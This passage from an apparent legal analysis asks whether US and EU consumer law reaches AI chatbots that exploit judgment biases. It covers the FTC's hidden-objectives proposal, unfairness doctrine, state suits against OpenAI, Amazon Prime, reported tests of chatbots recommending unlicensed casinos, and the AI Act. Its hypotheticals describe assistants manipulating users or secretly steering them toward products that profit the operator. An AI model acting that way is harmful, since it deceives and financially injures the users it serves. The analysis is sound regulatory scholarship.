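Commercial steering may even be easier to prove than ideological distortion. To show that the investment assistant favours one fund, the FTC needs the assistant's instructions and a record of what each fund pays the firm, whereas showing that an answer about history is ideologically distorted requires it to decide what an undistorted answer would be. Szóka and colleagues oppose the draft, but they accept that product advice based on a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. They compare it to a search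 engine's failure to mark sponsored results, which the FTC has long treated as potentially deceptive.

A rule about hidden goals also fits the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the hidden goal mattered more than the list of manipulative tactics.

The theory fits the other two cases less well because it depends on what customers expect. Few people expect a shop's chatbot to be impartial about the shop's own warranties, though they might if it had just given them frank advice about which washing machine to avoid. People who open a betting app know that the operator wants them to bet. The operator could also argue that it never steered anyone towards parlays, since it only set the recommender to raise revenue and the near-miss pattern emerged from that. Steptoe reads the proposal as aimed at deliberate design choices. The FTC could reply that the operator deliberately chose revenue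 as the target, a goal no customer asked for.

A company can avoid liability under the proposal by being truthful about its aims. Steptoe quotes the FTC's example of a clear and conspicuous notice that a system's outputs "prioritize certain objectives over what users request". Arnold & Porter add that a line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing obscures, may not be enough.

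The investment firm could disclose in every conversation that it earns more from the growth fund and has designed the assistant to recommend it. That would probably cure the deception about whose interests the assistant serves. It would not excuse a half-truth about the fund, such as mentioning last year's gain but not the loss before it. Even if the assistant gave both figures, it could still dwell on the gain, and the firm could go on profiting from savers who give recent gains too much weight. Under the SEC's withdrawn proposal, disclosing the conflict would not have been enough.

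### Objections to the proposal

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC disputes the FTC's account of what consumers expect. It argues that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. On this view, a company that ignores Colorado's law is more likely to be deceiving its customers than one that follows it. EPIC also argues that only Congress can override state AI laws, so the FTC cannot do so with a policy statement.

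The argument about expectations is incomplete, because people may expect a company to obey the law without realising that this changes the answers they get. But the argument doesn't help a firm that steers customers for money, because no law requires an assistant to favour the most profitable fund.

Szóka and colleagues doubt that AI companies have made the promises the FTC relies on. They describe OpenAI's statement that it is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" as puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody can measure or prove false. They also question the evidence of consumers' trust. The 90% figure comes from an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of Claude's users checked important facts and claims in their conversations. Users who didn't check may trust Claude, or they may be busy or lazy.

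This criticism is fair, and the FTC could answer it by surveying people about what they expect. If the survey described an assistant that earns a hidden commission, most respondents would probably say they expected the company to tell them about it, though this is only a guess until someone runs the survey.

Szóka and colleagues add that users can compare the answers of several AI services and switch. Someone who suspects a chatbot of political bias can easily do that, but a shopper who talks to one chatbot for two minutes at an online checkout has no reason to suspect anything.

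Their main objection is that most AI answers are not advertising, so the First Amendment gives them more protection. One of their examples, *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), suggests that this protection might depend on whether the speaker has a commercial interest in what it recommends. The court found two advertising claims for a diabetes book misleading, including a claim that its programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet. But it declined to judge the book's medical advice, because the publisher had no commercial interest in the treatments the book recommended. The shop behind the warranty chatbot does have a commercial interest, because it sells what the chatbot recommends.

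ICLE complains that the draft gives companies little idea of what would break the law. It also points to warnings that companies already give. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. ICLE doubts that a reasonable consumer would expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality.

Users cannot tell from a warning about errors which options those errors favour. A saver who knows that an assistant makes mistakes will assume that some favour safe funds and some favour risky ones. The saver has no reason to suspect that the mistakes consistently favour the fund that pays the firm more.

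ICLE's criticism of the FTC's position on state laws is stronger. ICLE knows of no state AI law that would force a company to violate the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter similarly suggest that rules against discrimination can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure, since a company could adjust its answers and tell users that it does so.

### One reasonable consumer and many messages

The FTC developed the deception test for advertisements that everybody saw in the same form. Investigators could show the Old Gold advertisement to a sample of smokers and ask what it meant. But a chatbot's reply may make sense only in light of earlier messages, and no other customer will see the same conversation.

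Personalisation can also make a misleading system look harmless. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers in ten equal groups, and ten sales pitches. Each pitch gives a false idea of the risk to half the people in one group and to nobody in the other nine. If the company sends the same pitch to everyone, it misleads 50 people, or 5%. If its system learns which pitch works on which group and sends each group that pitch, it misleads 500. Yet an investigator who tests each pitch on a cross-section of customers will find that each one misleads only 5%, well below the 15% in the Firestone case.

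The FTC's rule about targeted groups partly solves this. If the agency asks how each pitch affects the group that received it, the answer is 50%. But someone has to identify the groups, and a learning system may define them by combinations of signals that no person would think of, such as a narrow loss, a late hour and an old phone. In the extreme case, every customer is a group of one. The test then no longer uses a hypothetical reasonable consumer, and the FTC has to decide whether each actual customer reacted reasonably. Companies could justly complain that they could not have known in advance what the law required.

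Testing the system as a whole may work better. The legal definition covers practices, and a company's method of choosing a pitch for each customer is a practice. Investigators could have the company give a random group of customers a plain statement of the risk and let the system talk to the rest. They would then ask all the customers how large they thought the risk was. In the example, half of the customers who talked to the system would have a false idea of the risk, however the system had divided them up. The comparison would also separate the errors the system caused from those customers already had.

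### The suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general enforce state consumer protection laws, many of which resemble the FTC Act, and in 2026 several of them sued OpenAI. No court appears to have ruled on whether their allegations are true.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Its claims include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

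More states followed in October. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging deceptive practices and risks to minors (Filips, 2026, *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*). By the next day, eight states had sued, including Arizona, Iowa and Montana. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and exposes vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The eight suits rely on state consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*).

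Most of these claims concern safety promises. Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026) reports that Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", followed by the state's answer, "Not so." In its announcement, Arizona likewise accuses OpenAI of deceiving Arizonans about ChatGPT's safety. Anyone who believed a false promise of safety would have misjudged a risk because of the promise, not because of a bias. The claims are therefore more like the case against Firestone than a case against the warranty chatbot.

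Part of Florida's complaint comes closer to exploited judgment. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists an alleged failure to warn users about behavioural addiction. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* quotes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of "the exploitation of users" and of addicting children to a tool that "feigns human compassion". A chatbot can keep a lonely teenager talking by seeming to care, without making a false claim about the product. But the weakness allegedly exploited here is emotional attachment, so a court could probably decide the claim without considering whether a company may profit from customers who misjudge odds.

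## Unfair and abusive practices in United States law

If a shop's chatbot states the 1% risk clearly and then frightens the customer into paying $18 for cover worth $5, the shop has deceived nobody, but the FTC could still call the sale unfair. Section 5 of the FTC Act also bans unfair practices, and that ban doesn't require a false belief. It depends on how much a practice harms consumers, what they or competition gained from it, and whether consumers could have protected themselves, which is hard to judge when they don't know they are making an error.

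### The three elements

Congress wrote the test into 15 U.S.C. 45(n) in 1994. The FTC can declare a practice unfair only if:

- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

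The FTC's test was once looser. Herrine's *Unfairness, Reconstructed* describes a 1964 rule on cigarette labels in which the agency also considered whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". In 1978 the FTC proposed restrictions on television advertising to children, including a ban on all advertisements aimed at those under eight. Businesses and Congress reacted furiously, and in 1980 the agency issued a policy statement that dropped the moral language and concentrated on injury. That statement became the basis of the 1994 law, so anyone who wants the FTC to protect people from their own predictable errors has to use a test that was meant to calm fears of paternalism.

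### What 100,000 overpayments add up to

Suppose 100,000 customers buy the appliance cover, paying $1.8 million in total. About 1,000 of them have an appliance break down and receive $500 each, so the customers as a group lose $1.3 million, an average of $13 each.

Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic UDAP* (unfair and deceptive acts and practices) that the FTC's policy excludes injuries that are "trivial or merely speculative". The FTC can add small losses together, however, so even a loss of $13 could count toward a substantial injury. In *Orkin Exterminating Co. v. FTC* (1988), a pest-control company had promised over 200,000 customers that their annual fees would not rise, then raised them. It collected more than $7 million extra over four years, or about $34 per customer, and a federal appeals court agreed that the injury was substantial.

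The $1.3 million figure assumes that the cover is worth only its average payout, but people who dislike risk will pay more than that. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they have, and that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. On that assumption, the most that someone with wealth W should pay to remove a 1% risk of losing $500 is

W × (1 − (1 − 500/W)^0.01)

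The cover is worth $5.27 to someone with $5,000 and $6.91 to someone with $1,000. It is worth $18 only to someone who has about $515 in total and would lose nearly all of it in a breakdown. Even if every buyer had just $1,000, the total injury would be about $1.1 million.

According to Herrine, defenders of a narrow unfairness test exclude emotional harm but accept that subjective value can be real, as when a customer wants kosher food. A shop could argue that peace of mind also has real value, at least for customers whom its chatbot had not made anxious.

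The FTC would also have to show how much of the loss the chatbot caused. If 40,000 of the buyers would have bought the cover even if they had been told the odds plainly, the chatbot caused only the other 60,000 overpayments, which total $780,000.

The shop's profit doesn't count as a benefit, because the statute weighs only benefits to consumers and competition. But the shop could argue that it uses the profit to cut its appliance prices. If it passed on all $1.3 million, its customers as a group would lose nothing. Those who bought cover would be subsidising those who declined it, and the FTC would have to explain why that was worse than higher appliance prices for everyone. Herrine thinks regulators have to consider who gains and who loses in such cases, as well as the totals.

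### Whether buyers could have avoided the loss

The *Orkin* court reasoned that consumers can avoid an injury in advance if they have reason to expect it and the means to avoid it. The warranty chatbot's customers have the means, since they can say no, but they may have no reason to expect a loss, because overweighting a small risk feels prudent. The shop can see the error in its sales data. On this argument, a predictable bias makes the harm foreseeable to the seller but not to the buyer, so the buyer cannot reasonably avoid it.

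The usual objection is that the buyer made a free and informed choice. Gillis and colleagues explain that harm resulting from such a choice is not unfair. Howard Beales, a former head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote that if consumers could have chosen differently, "the commission should respect that choice". The warranty customer knew the price, the repair cost and the risk, and could have worked out in a few seconds that 1% of $500 is $5. The argument from bias also seems too broad, because if every predictable error made a loss unavoidable, the FTC could attack any product that people tend to overvalue.

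Herrine replies that avoidability is a matter of degree and that regulators have to decide how much effort to expect of people. In the warranty case, this depends on what the chatbot tells the customer.

| What the chatbot does | What the customer must do to avoid overpaying | Reasonably avoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives the breakdown rate | Find a figure that the shop has and the customer doesn't | Probably not |
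| Gives the rate after several frightening stories | Notice the figure and set the stories aside | Open to argument |
| Starts by saying that the average payout is $5 | Compare $5 with $18 | Probably |

Abito and Salant found that people value an extended warranty much less once they learn the product's failure rate, but some of them may still give the risk too much weight.

In its 1980 statement, the FTC says it aims to stop sellers who unreasonably create or take advantage of "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", not to second-guess purchases. A bias can be such an obstacle even if the seller did not create it. This argument is more limited than the claim that every bias makes harm unavoidable. The word "unreasonably" would protect a shop that merely stocks the cover, but would give less protection to one whose chatbot holds back the 1% figure because customers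 who hear it early buy less.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over the way it enrolled people in Prime, its paid membership programme. During checkout, many customers saw a page with a large orange button, labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Delivery" in one version, and a less noticeable blue link for declining. Clicking the button started a free trial of Prime, even if the customer never finished the purchase. The trial became a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. The price and renewal terms were in small print at the bottom of the page.

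Amazon argued that customers had consented by clicking. In its *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington disagreed that this settled the matter. The page also included a blue link, but the court held that a reasonable consumer could have believed that the orange button was the only way to continue to checkout, or that it concerned only delivery speed.

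The FTC also alleged that Amazon knew the design was leading customers to enrol unintentionally. According to the complaint, the company made the page clearer in 2020, lost subscribers as a result, and reversed the changes. If so, the fall in sign-ups roughly measures how many had depended on confusion. One internal document called unintended enrolment "an unspoken cancer", although several employees testified that it affected only a small number of customers.

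In its September 17 *Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington sided with the FTC on one point, finding that Amazon had taken customers' billing details before telling them the terms. The judge left a jury to decide whether the terms were clear, whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple.

Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the FTC and Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict, and that Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* puts the number of affected customers at about 35 million. Amazon must also give customers a clear button for declining Prime. Neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt,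 according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

The case helps answer the objection about free choice because it shows that a click does not prove informed consent and that a way out may not count if customers are likely to miss it. It gives weaker support to the claim that a bias makes harm unavoidable. The FTC relied heavily on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which sets specific rules for subscriptions that renew automatically. The judge analysed the section 5 claim together with the claim about consent under that Act, so the ruling on consent did not depend on the three elements of unfairness. Amazon's customers were also confused about what a button did, whereas the warranty customer knows that the chatbot is selling a warranty and has misjudged only the warranty's value.

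### More than informed choice?

Herrine argues that the objection about free choice comes from a view of markets rather than from the statute. For about four decades, officials of both parties assumed that informed consumers would discipline bad sellers by shopping elsewhere. Regulators therefore concentrated on giving people information, and assumed that anyone who had it could avoid most harms. Herrine calls this the consumer sovereignty framework and points out that 45(n) does not mention it.

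Herrine's alternative treats unfairness as a tool against sellers who use their power over consumers to profit at consumers' expense. Regulators would use surveys, interviews and observation to work out what people would want if they had enough time, information and options. For the warranty, they might show buyers the odds and the average payout a week after the sale and ask whether they still wanted the cover. If most said no, that would be good evidence that the sale had not served their interests.

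This would give officials more room to substitute their own judgment for that of consumers. Herrine accepts the risk, but argues that the three elements, the courts and Congress would keep it in check. In *Chamber of Commerce v. CFPB* (2023), a federal judge in Texas stopped the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, from having its bank examiners treat discrimination as an unfair practice. The judge held that such an important step needed clear permission from Congress. Herrine calls the reasoning confused, since Congress chose the word "unfair" because nobody could list every bad practice in advance. But a rule against profiting from biases could face the same challenge.

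In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that no such rule is needed. He says the law of fraud, the FTC Act and state consumer statutes already cover manipulative design, such as fake countdown timers and hidden pre-ticked boxes. He also thinks laws about particular technologies become outdated quickly, favour large companies that can lobby over the details, and require knowledge that legislators don't have.

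One of Dickinson's examples closely resembles the warranty case. He describes online checkouts that warn customers that their purchase is "unprotected" and offer them insurance, sometimes for nearly the price of the product. He considers this annoying but easy to get past, and says that customers can punish it by shopping elsewhere. But they can only do that if they realise they overpaid, and most warranty buyers never find out. Unlike a checkout warning, a chatbot can also adapt to each customer.

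Dickinson's own account of consumer law suggests that it leaves a gap for true statements that exploit a bias. In *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2025), Dickinson writes that consumer law has historically tried to keep transactions voluntary and free of deception, while newer bans on manipulation, such as the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, also cover offers that are truthful but especially persuasive. His claim that existing law is enough therefore works well for deception, but for true statements that exploit a bias, his position is closer to saying that the law should leave them alone.

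### Applying the test to a system that learns

Gillis and colleagues examined how the unfairness test would apply to algorithms that discriminate in lending. They trained hundreds of models on public data about incomes, credit risk and mortgages, and compared which ones would be acceptable under different readings of the law. The results often depended on questions that regulators have never answered. For example, one credit model would be acceptable if substantial injury began at a 15-point gap between men's and women's approval rates, but not if it began at 10 points.

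The betting app raises the same question of where to set the threshold. For someone who stakes $20 a week, choosing parlays over single bets costs only about $3 more each week, but $167 more over a year. The statute doesn't specify whether to measure the injury per bet, per customer or across the whole app, although *Orkin* suggests adding up the losses.

Gillis and colleagues point out that people can't easily avoid the effects of algorithms they cannot see into, especially when many companies use similar ones. This also complicates Dickinson's advice to shop elsewhere. A bettor may not know that the app offers parlays after a near miss, and switching will not help if rival apps have learned the same pattern. The operator would reply that nobody has to accept a parlay. In the manual that the Texas judge struck down, the CFPB answered that kind of defence by focusing on whether a practice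 hinders a consumer's decision, not whether the consumer could have made a better one.

Balancing is the least settled element. If the benefits include everything a recommender does, such as helping people find a match quickly, almost any system will pass. Gillis and colleagues prefer to look only at the specific practice and the benefits that strictly require it. For the betting app, that would mean comparing the recommender with a version that ignores near misses.

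Someone must still decide how to weigh the harm against the benefit. Suppose that ignoring near misses would save customers $1 million a year but cost people who really enjoy parlays $400,000 by making their offers less relevant. If a dollar saved counts as much as a dollar lost, the original system is unfair. Gillis and colleagues tried exchange rates from one-for-one to four-for-one in their simulation. At four-for-one, each point of lost accuracy had to reduce disparity by four points. Under that rule, customers would have to save at least $1.6 million for the original system to be unfair, so the operator could keep its near-miss offers.

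### Chatbots that recommend unlicensed casinos

General-purpose chatbots can also lead people to costly gambling, even without a betting company's data. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes tests that Investigate Europe, a journalists' cooperative, ran on seven leading chatbots in ten European countries. Over two weeks, reporters made requests such as which casinos had the biggest bonuses or which sites didn't check a player's age. Three quarters of the replies recommended sites without a European licence.

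When reporters asked for the top ten casinos "not on Gamstop", the British scheme that lets people block themselves from licensed gambling sites, all seven chatbots suggested sites that might get around it. When a reporter in Greece made a more ordinary request, for casinos with good bonuses and fast payouts, ChatGPT recommended ten that were all on the Greek regulator's blacklist. Anthropic's Claude was the most likely to avoid naming unlicensed casinos. OpenAI said ChatGPT had provided factual information and lawful alternatives, and Microsoft said its Copilot had several layers of protection.

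The tests do not show how often this happens in normal use, because reporters chose many of the prompts to provoke it. They also give no evidence that the AI companies earned anything from the recommendations. The head of a Portuguese research centre blamed the huge number of promotional pages that illegal casinos put online, which end up in training data. If so, the recommendations would be the result of careless design rather than steering.

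An unfairness claim doesn't require intent or profit, however, so the FTC could bring one if chatbots gave American users similar answers. Users could lose money to fraudulent sites, which is clearly an injury. The person who asked about bonuses had no reason to expect a blacklisted casino and could not reasonably have avoided one without checking every name.

The person who asked for a way around Gamstop is a harder case. On Beales's view, the FTC should respect that request as the person's choice. But joining the scheme was also a choice, and people make it because they expect to want to gamble later and don't trust themselves to refuse. It seems odd to respect only the later choice. The FTC could also cite US states' self-exclusion programmes as evidence of public policy.

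### Abusive practices in consumer finance

The closest match in American law to the exploitation of judgment biases is the ban on abusive practices in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand the terms of a financial product. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of:

- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions;
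- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using the product;
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests.

This wording does not require the company to have caused the misunderstanding or said anything false. It also does not separately require that the consumer could not have avoided the harm. Herrine suggests that Congress was listing situations in which it is presumptively unreasonable to expect people to avoid the harm.

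Suppose a bank's chatbot sells credit card customers an $18 plan that cancels $500 of debt if they lose their job, which has a 1% chance of happening. The sums are the same as for the appliance cover. If customers believe the chance is 14% and the bank knows it, the bank is profiting from their lack of understanding. The bank could argue that job loss is a risk the plan protects against, not a risk of the plan itself. The CFPB could answer that the plan's own risk is the 99% chance of paying $18 for nothing, which customers have failed to understand.

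The test is less suited to customers who know that the risk is 1% but act as if it were 4%, because in one sense they understand it. The CFPB might argue that these customers were unable to protect their interests, but a court could require something more serious than a common quirk of judgment. Much would also depend on what counts as "unreasonable". A bank that charged $6 for the plan would be taking advantage of the same error, but hardly to an unreasonable degree.

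The test covers only consumer finance because Congress wrote it for the CFPB, which it created after predatory mortgages helped bring about the 2007 financial crisis. It applies to companies that offer consumer financial products and to their service providers. Sports bets and ordinary appliance warranties are not such products. Dodd-Frank also excludes the business of insurance and stops the CFPB from enforcing the ban against firms acting in a capacity that the SEC regulates. The company that owns the investment assistant clearly takes advantage of a customer's reliance, but the CFPB cannot enforce the ban against it if it is acting as a registered investment adviser.

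### Federal retreat and state law

Even within consumer finance, a ban has little effect without enforcement. Three weeks into President Trump's second term, the CFPB ordered its staff to stop investigative work, and in December 2025 Gillis and colleagues described federal enforcement in this area as shrinking. The FTC has remained more active, and its commissioners unanimously approved the Amazon settlement in September 2025. However, its July 2026 proposal on AI systems with hidden objectives relies on the ban on deceptive practices rather than the ban on unfair ones.

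State laws could fill some of the gap. All 50 states have laws similar to the FTC Act, but unlike that Act, they generally let consumers sue. Many states also let consumers who win recover their lawyers' fees, or set a minimum amount of damages. Without these provisions, a consumer who lost $13 would have little reason to hire a lawyer.

Some state tests are also broader than the federal one. Herrine notes that many states still use the factors from the 1964 cigarette rule. A bettor in one of those states could argue that sending parlay offers right after near misses is "oppressive" or "unscrupulous", and a court might agree without deciding whether the bettor could have avoided the loss. Few states ban abusive practices by name, but Dodd-Frank lets state attorneys general enforce the federal ban. New York's attorney general has pursued cases that the CFPB dropped.

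These laws have large exemptions, though. Gillis and colleagues cite 2018 figures showing that 21 states exempted insurance companies and seven exempted most lenders. If one of those 21 states classed the $18 cover as insurance, the buyer might have no claim there. Five states did not let consumers recover lawyers' fees, and two made consumers who lost pay the company's fees.

It is also uncertain whether courts will apply state consumer laws to new kinds of harm. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) concludes that these laws probably cover AI systems in lending when the harm resembles a traditional violation, such as fraud or discrimination. It adds that the laws usually apply only after someone has been harmed, and do not require companies to test their systems beforehand. California, Oregon, New Jersey and Massachusetts have said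 that biased AI systems can violate their consumer laws, but they were referring to discrimination, not errors of judgment about risk. A customer who overpaid because of a true story about a flooded kitchen would be asking a state court to extend the law, since the harm doesn't closely resemble fraud or discrimination.

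## Unfair influence under European and Australian law

A customer who overpaid for insurance because of a true story about a flooded kitchen would have a better chance in a European court. EU consumer law covers practices that distort a customer's decision, even if they create no false belief. Its main statute, the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, and every member state has written it into national law. The EU has since added rules for online platforms and AI systems. In November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed replacing the Directive.

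### How the Directive works

The Directive's most specific rules are in its first annex, which lists practices that are always unfair. For instance, traders may not make materially inaccurate claims about the danger to a family's personal security if it doesn't buy a product, or claim that a product helps people win games of chance. Both rules protect people who misjudge risks, but neither covers the warranty chatbot or the betting app, because they never make such claims.

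The Directive also bans misleading practices. Under Article 6, a practice can mislead through its overall presentation even if every fact in it is correct. Traders may not mislead people about a product's risks, among other matters. Article 7 covers omitting material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed decision. Under both articles, the practice must be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful.

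Article 7 deals better than American deception law with errors that the seller did not create, because it depends on what the customer needs to know rather than on what the seller's silence implied. A shop that sells warranties, knows that 5% of its televisions fail, and stays silent when a buyer assumes that 14% do is therefore easier to challenge in Europe. Demand for warranties fell in Abito and Salant's experiments when participants learned the failure rate. This is good evidence that buyers need the information, even if the shop argues that people have always bought warranties without it.

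A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure, even without force or threats, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Under Article 9, a court considers factors such as timing and persistence, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment.

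This rule applies only where there is pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a telephone company had couriers bring contracts to customers' homes and wait while they signed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that this was not aggressive in itself, but could become so if, for example, the courier suggested that anyone who delayed would get worse terms. A customer who can ignore the warranty chatbot and check out is under less pressure than someone with a courier waiting at the door. The investment assistant has some power over a saver who relies on it, but praising a fund is not obviously pressure.

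The betting app comes closest of the three to undue influence because of its timing. A narrow loss is hardly a grave misfortune, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive gives a similar example, in which a trader knows that a consumer has bought games of chance inside a video game and exploits that tendency by targeting the consumer with similar offers. The Commission thinks this can amount to undue influence. The guidance does not bind courts, though, and a judge might question whether the trader applied any pressure.

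A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive can still be unfair under the general clause in Article 5(2), which has two conditions:

- the practice is contrary to professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith;
- it materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision and so causing a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken.

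The general clause fits cases of exploited bias better than the other rules because it requires neither a false belief nor pressure. It also requires no minimum loss, so an overpayment of $13 is enough.

Professional diligence is a vaguer condition. Because the standard requires "honest" practice, a shop could not defend promoting warranties with stories about breakdowns merely by showing that every retailer does it. It would also struggle to defend as good faith holding back the 1% figure because customers who hear it early buy less. It could much more easily defend telling a true story about a flood and then stating the odds clearly.

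Article 5(3) sets a different standard for practices that affect vulnerable people. If a trader could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort the behaviour only of an identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, a court judges it by its effect on the average member of that group. A company whose sales data show that a pitch works mainly on customers over 80 would struggle to claim that it couldn't foresee this. It is less clear that people who overweight small probabilities form such a group, because they are neither infirm nor especially credulous, and there are too many of them.

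### Whether the average consumer has biases

If most people overweight small probabilities, a warranty pitch should arguably be judged by its effect on people who do. The Court of Justice considered this issue in November 2024 in *Compass Banca* (C-646/22). Compass Banca, an Italian lender, had offered customers personal loans and insurance together. Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2024), a legal blog, reports that the lender said it had made clear that the insurance was optional. The Italian consumer authority still asked it to wait seven days between the two contracts. When the lender refused, the authority ruled that framing the two products as a package was an aggressive practice.

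An Italian court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer is perfectly rational or has the limitations that psychologists describe. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, the Court held that a reasonably well-informed person may still have limited ability to make decisions, and that courts may take cognitive biases into account. The Court added that the mere risk of a bias does not mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour.

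The Court also held that offering a loan and insurance at the same time is not aggressive or unfair in all circumstances. But once an authority has found such a practice unfair, it may require a reasonable cooling-off period, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the ruling "a cautious update" of the average consumer. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, approves of parts of the ruling and criticises others, but agrees that it allows courts to change how they construct the average consumer. The caution is understandable, because nearly every advertisement would be open to challenge if a possible bias were enough to make a practice unfair.

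The ruling leaves national courts to decide what evidence of distortion is enough. Suppose 400,000 customers talk to the warranty chatbot and 100,000 of them buy cover. An experiment shows that 60,000 of the buyers would have declined if the chatbot had stated the odds plainly. The chatbot therefore changed the decision of 60% of buyers, but only 15% of the people it talked to. The shop would argue that the average consumer resisted the pitch, while the authority would argue that a bias that cost 60,000 ordinary people money can't be put down to unusual foolishness.

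The Directive's preamble states that the average consumer test is not statistical, so national judges have to use their own judgment about how a typical consumer would react. They also have to distinguish a common bias from gullibility. Luzak (2025), in *European "consumer" notion*, welcomes the Court's statement that a careless practice is not banned if it would "only" mislead "a very credulous or naïve consumer". Someone who believes that a chatbot can foresee which washing machine will break is probably naïve in that sense, but someone who misjudges a 1% risk is not.

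A cooling-off period is a promising remedy for the warranty chatbot. A flooded kitchen may seem less likely to the customer a week later, and a customer who wanted the cover for good reasons could still buy it. A cooling-off period would do little for the betting app's users, because the match may be over within the hour.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI outright. Two of its bans cover harmful influence and have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques used on anybody, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets both bans, but they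 do not bind courts.

**Technique.** Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's consciousness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. An image that flashes too quickly for anyone to notice would be subliminal. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as those meant to influence people, or that objectively aim to, in a way that undermines their autonomy. They add that such techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or a person's situation.

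The guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from human feedback, without anybody intending it. The betting operator never planned to pursue people after a near miss, but an operator can't count on the word "purposefully" to exempt it from the ban when nobody chose the technique. A court could, however, read "purposefully" more strictly than the Commission does.

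The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A regulator can therefore rely on either a firm's instructions to its chatbot or data showing a change in customers' behaviour.

**Impaired decision.** Article 5(1)(a) also requires that the technique appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission interprets this wording in line with the Directive, where it first appeared. A shop could argue that a customer who knows the price, the repair cost and the 1% risk is informed, however frightened they are. The regulator's best answer is that an informed decision requires the ability to use the information as well as having it. *Compass Banca* gives this some support.

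The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the guidelines take account of its severity, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. According to the Act's preamble, harms can also build up over time. One example in the guidelines is a wellbeing chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise so hard that they risk heart attacks.

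**Listed vulnerabilities.** Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act covers only systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or proof of an impaired decision. The Commission's guidelines accept that a social or economic situation may include temporary conditions such as heavy debt, but they exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. The same reasoning excludes an ordinary judgment bias, which nearly everyone has.

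The three cases fare differently under these elements.

| Element | Warranty chatbot | Betting app | Investment assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
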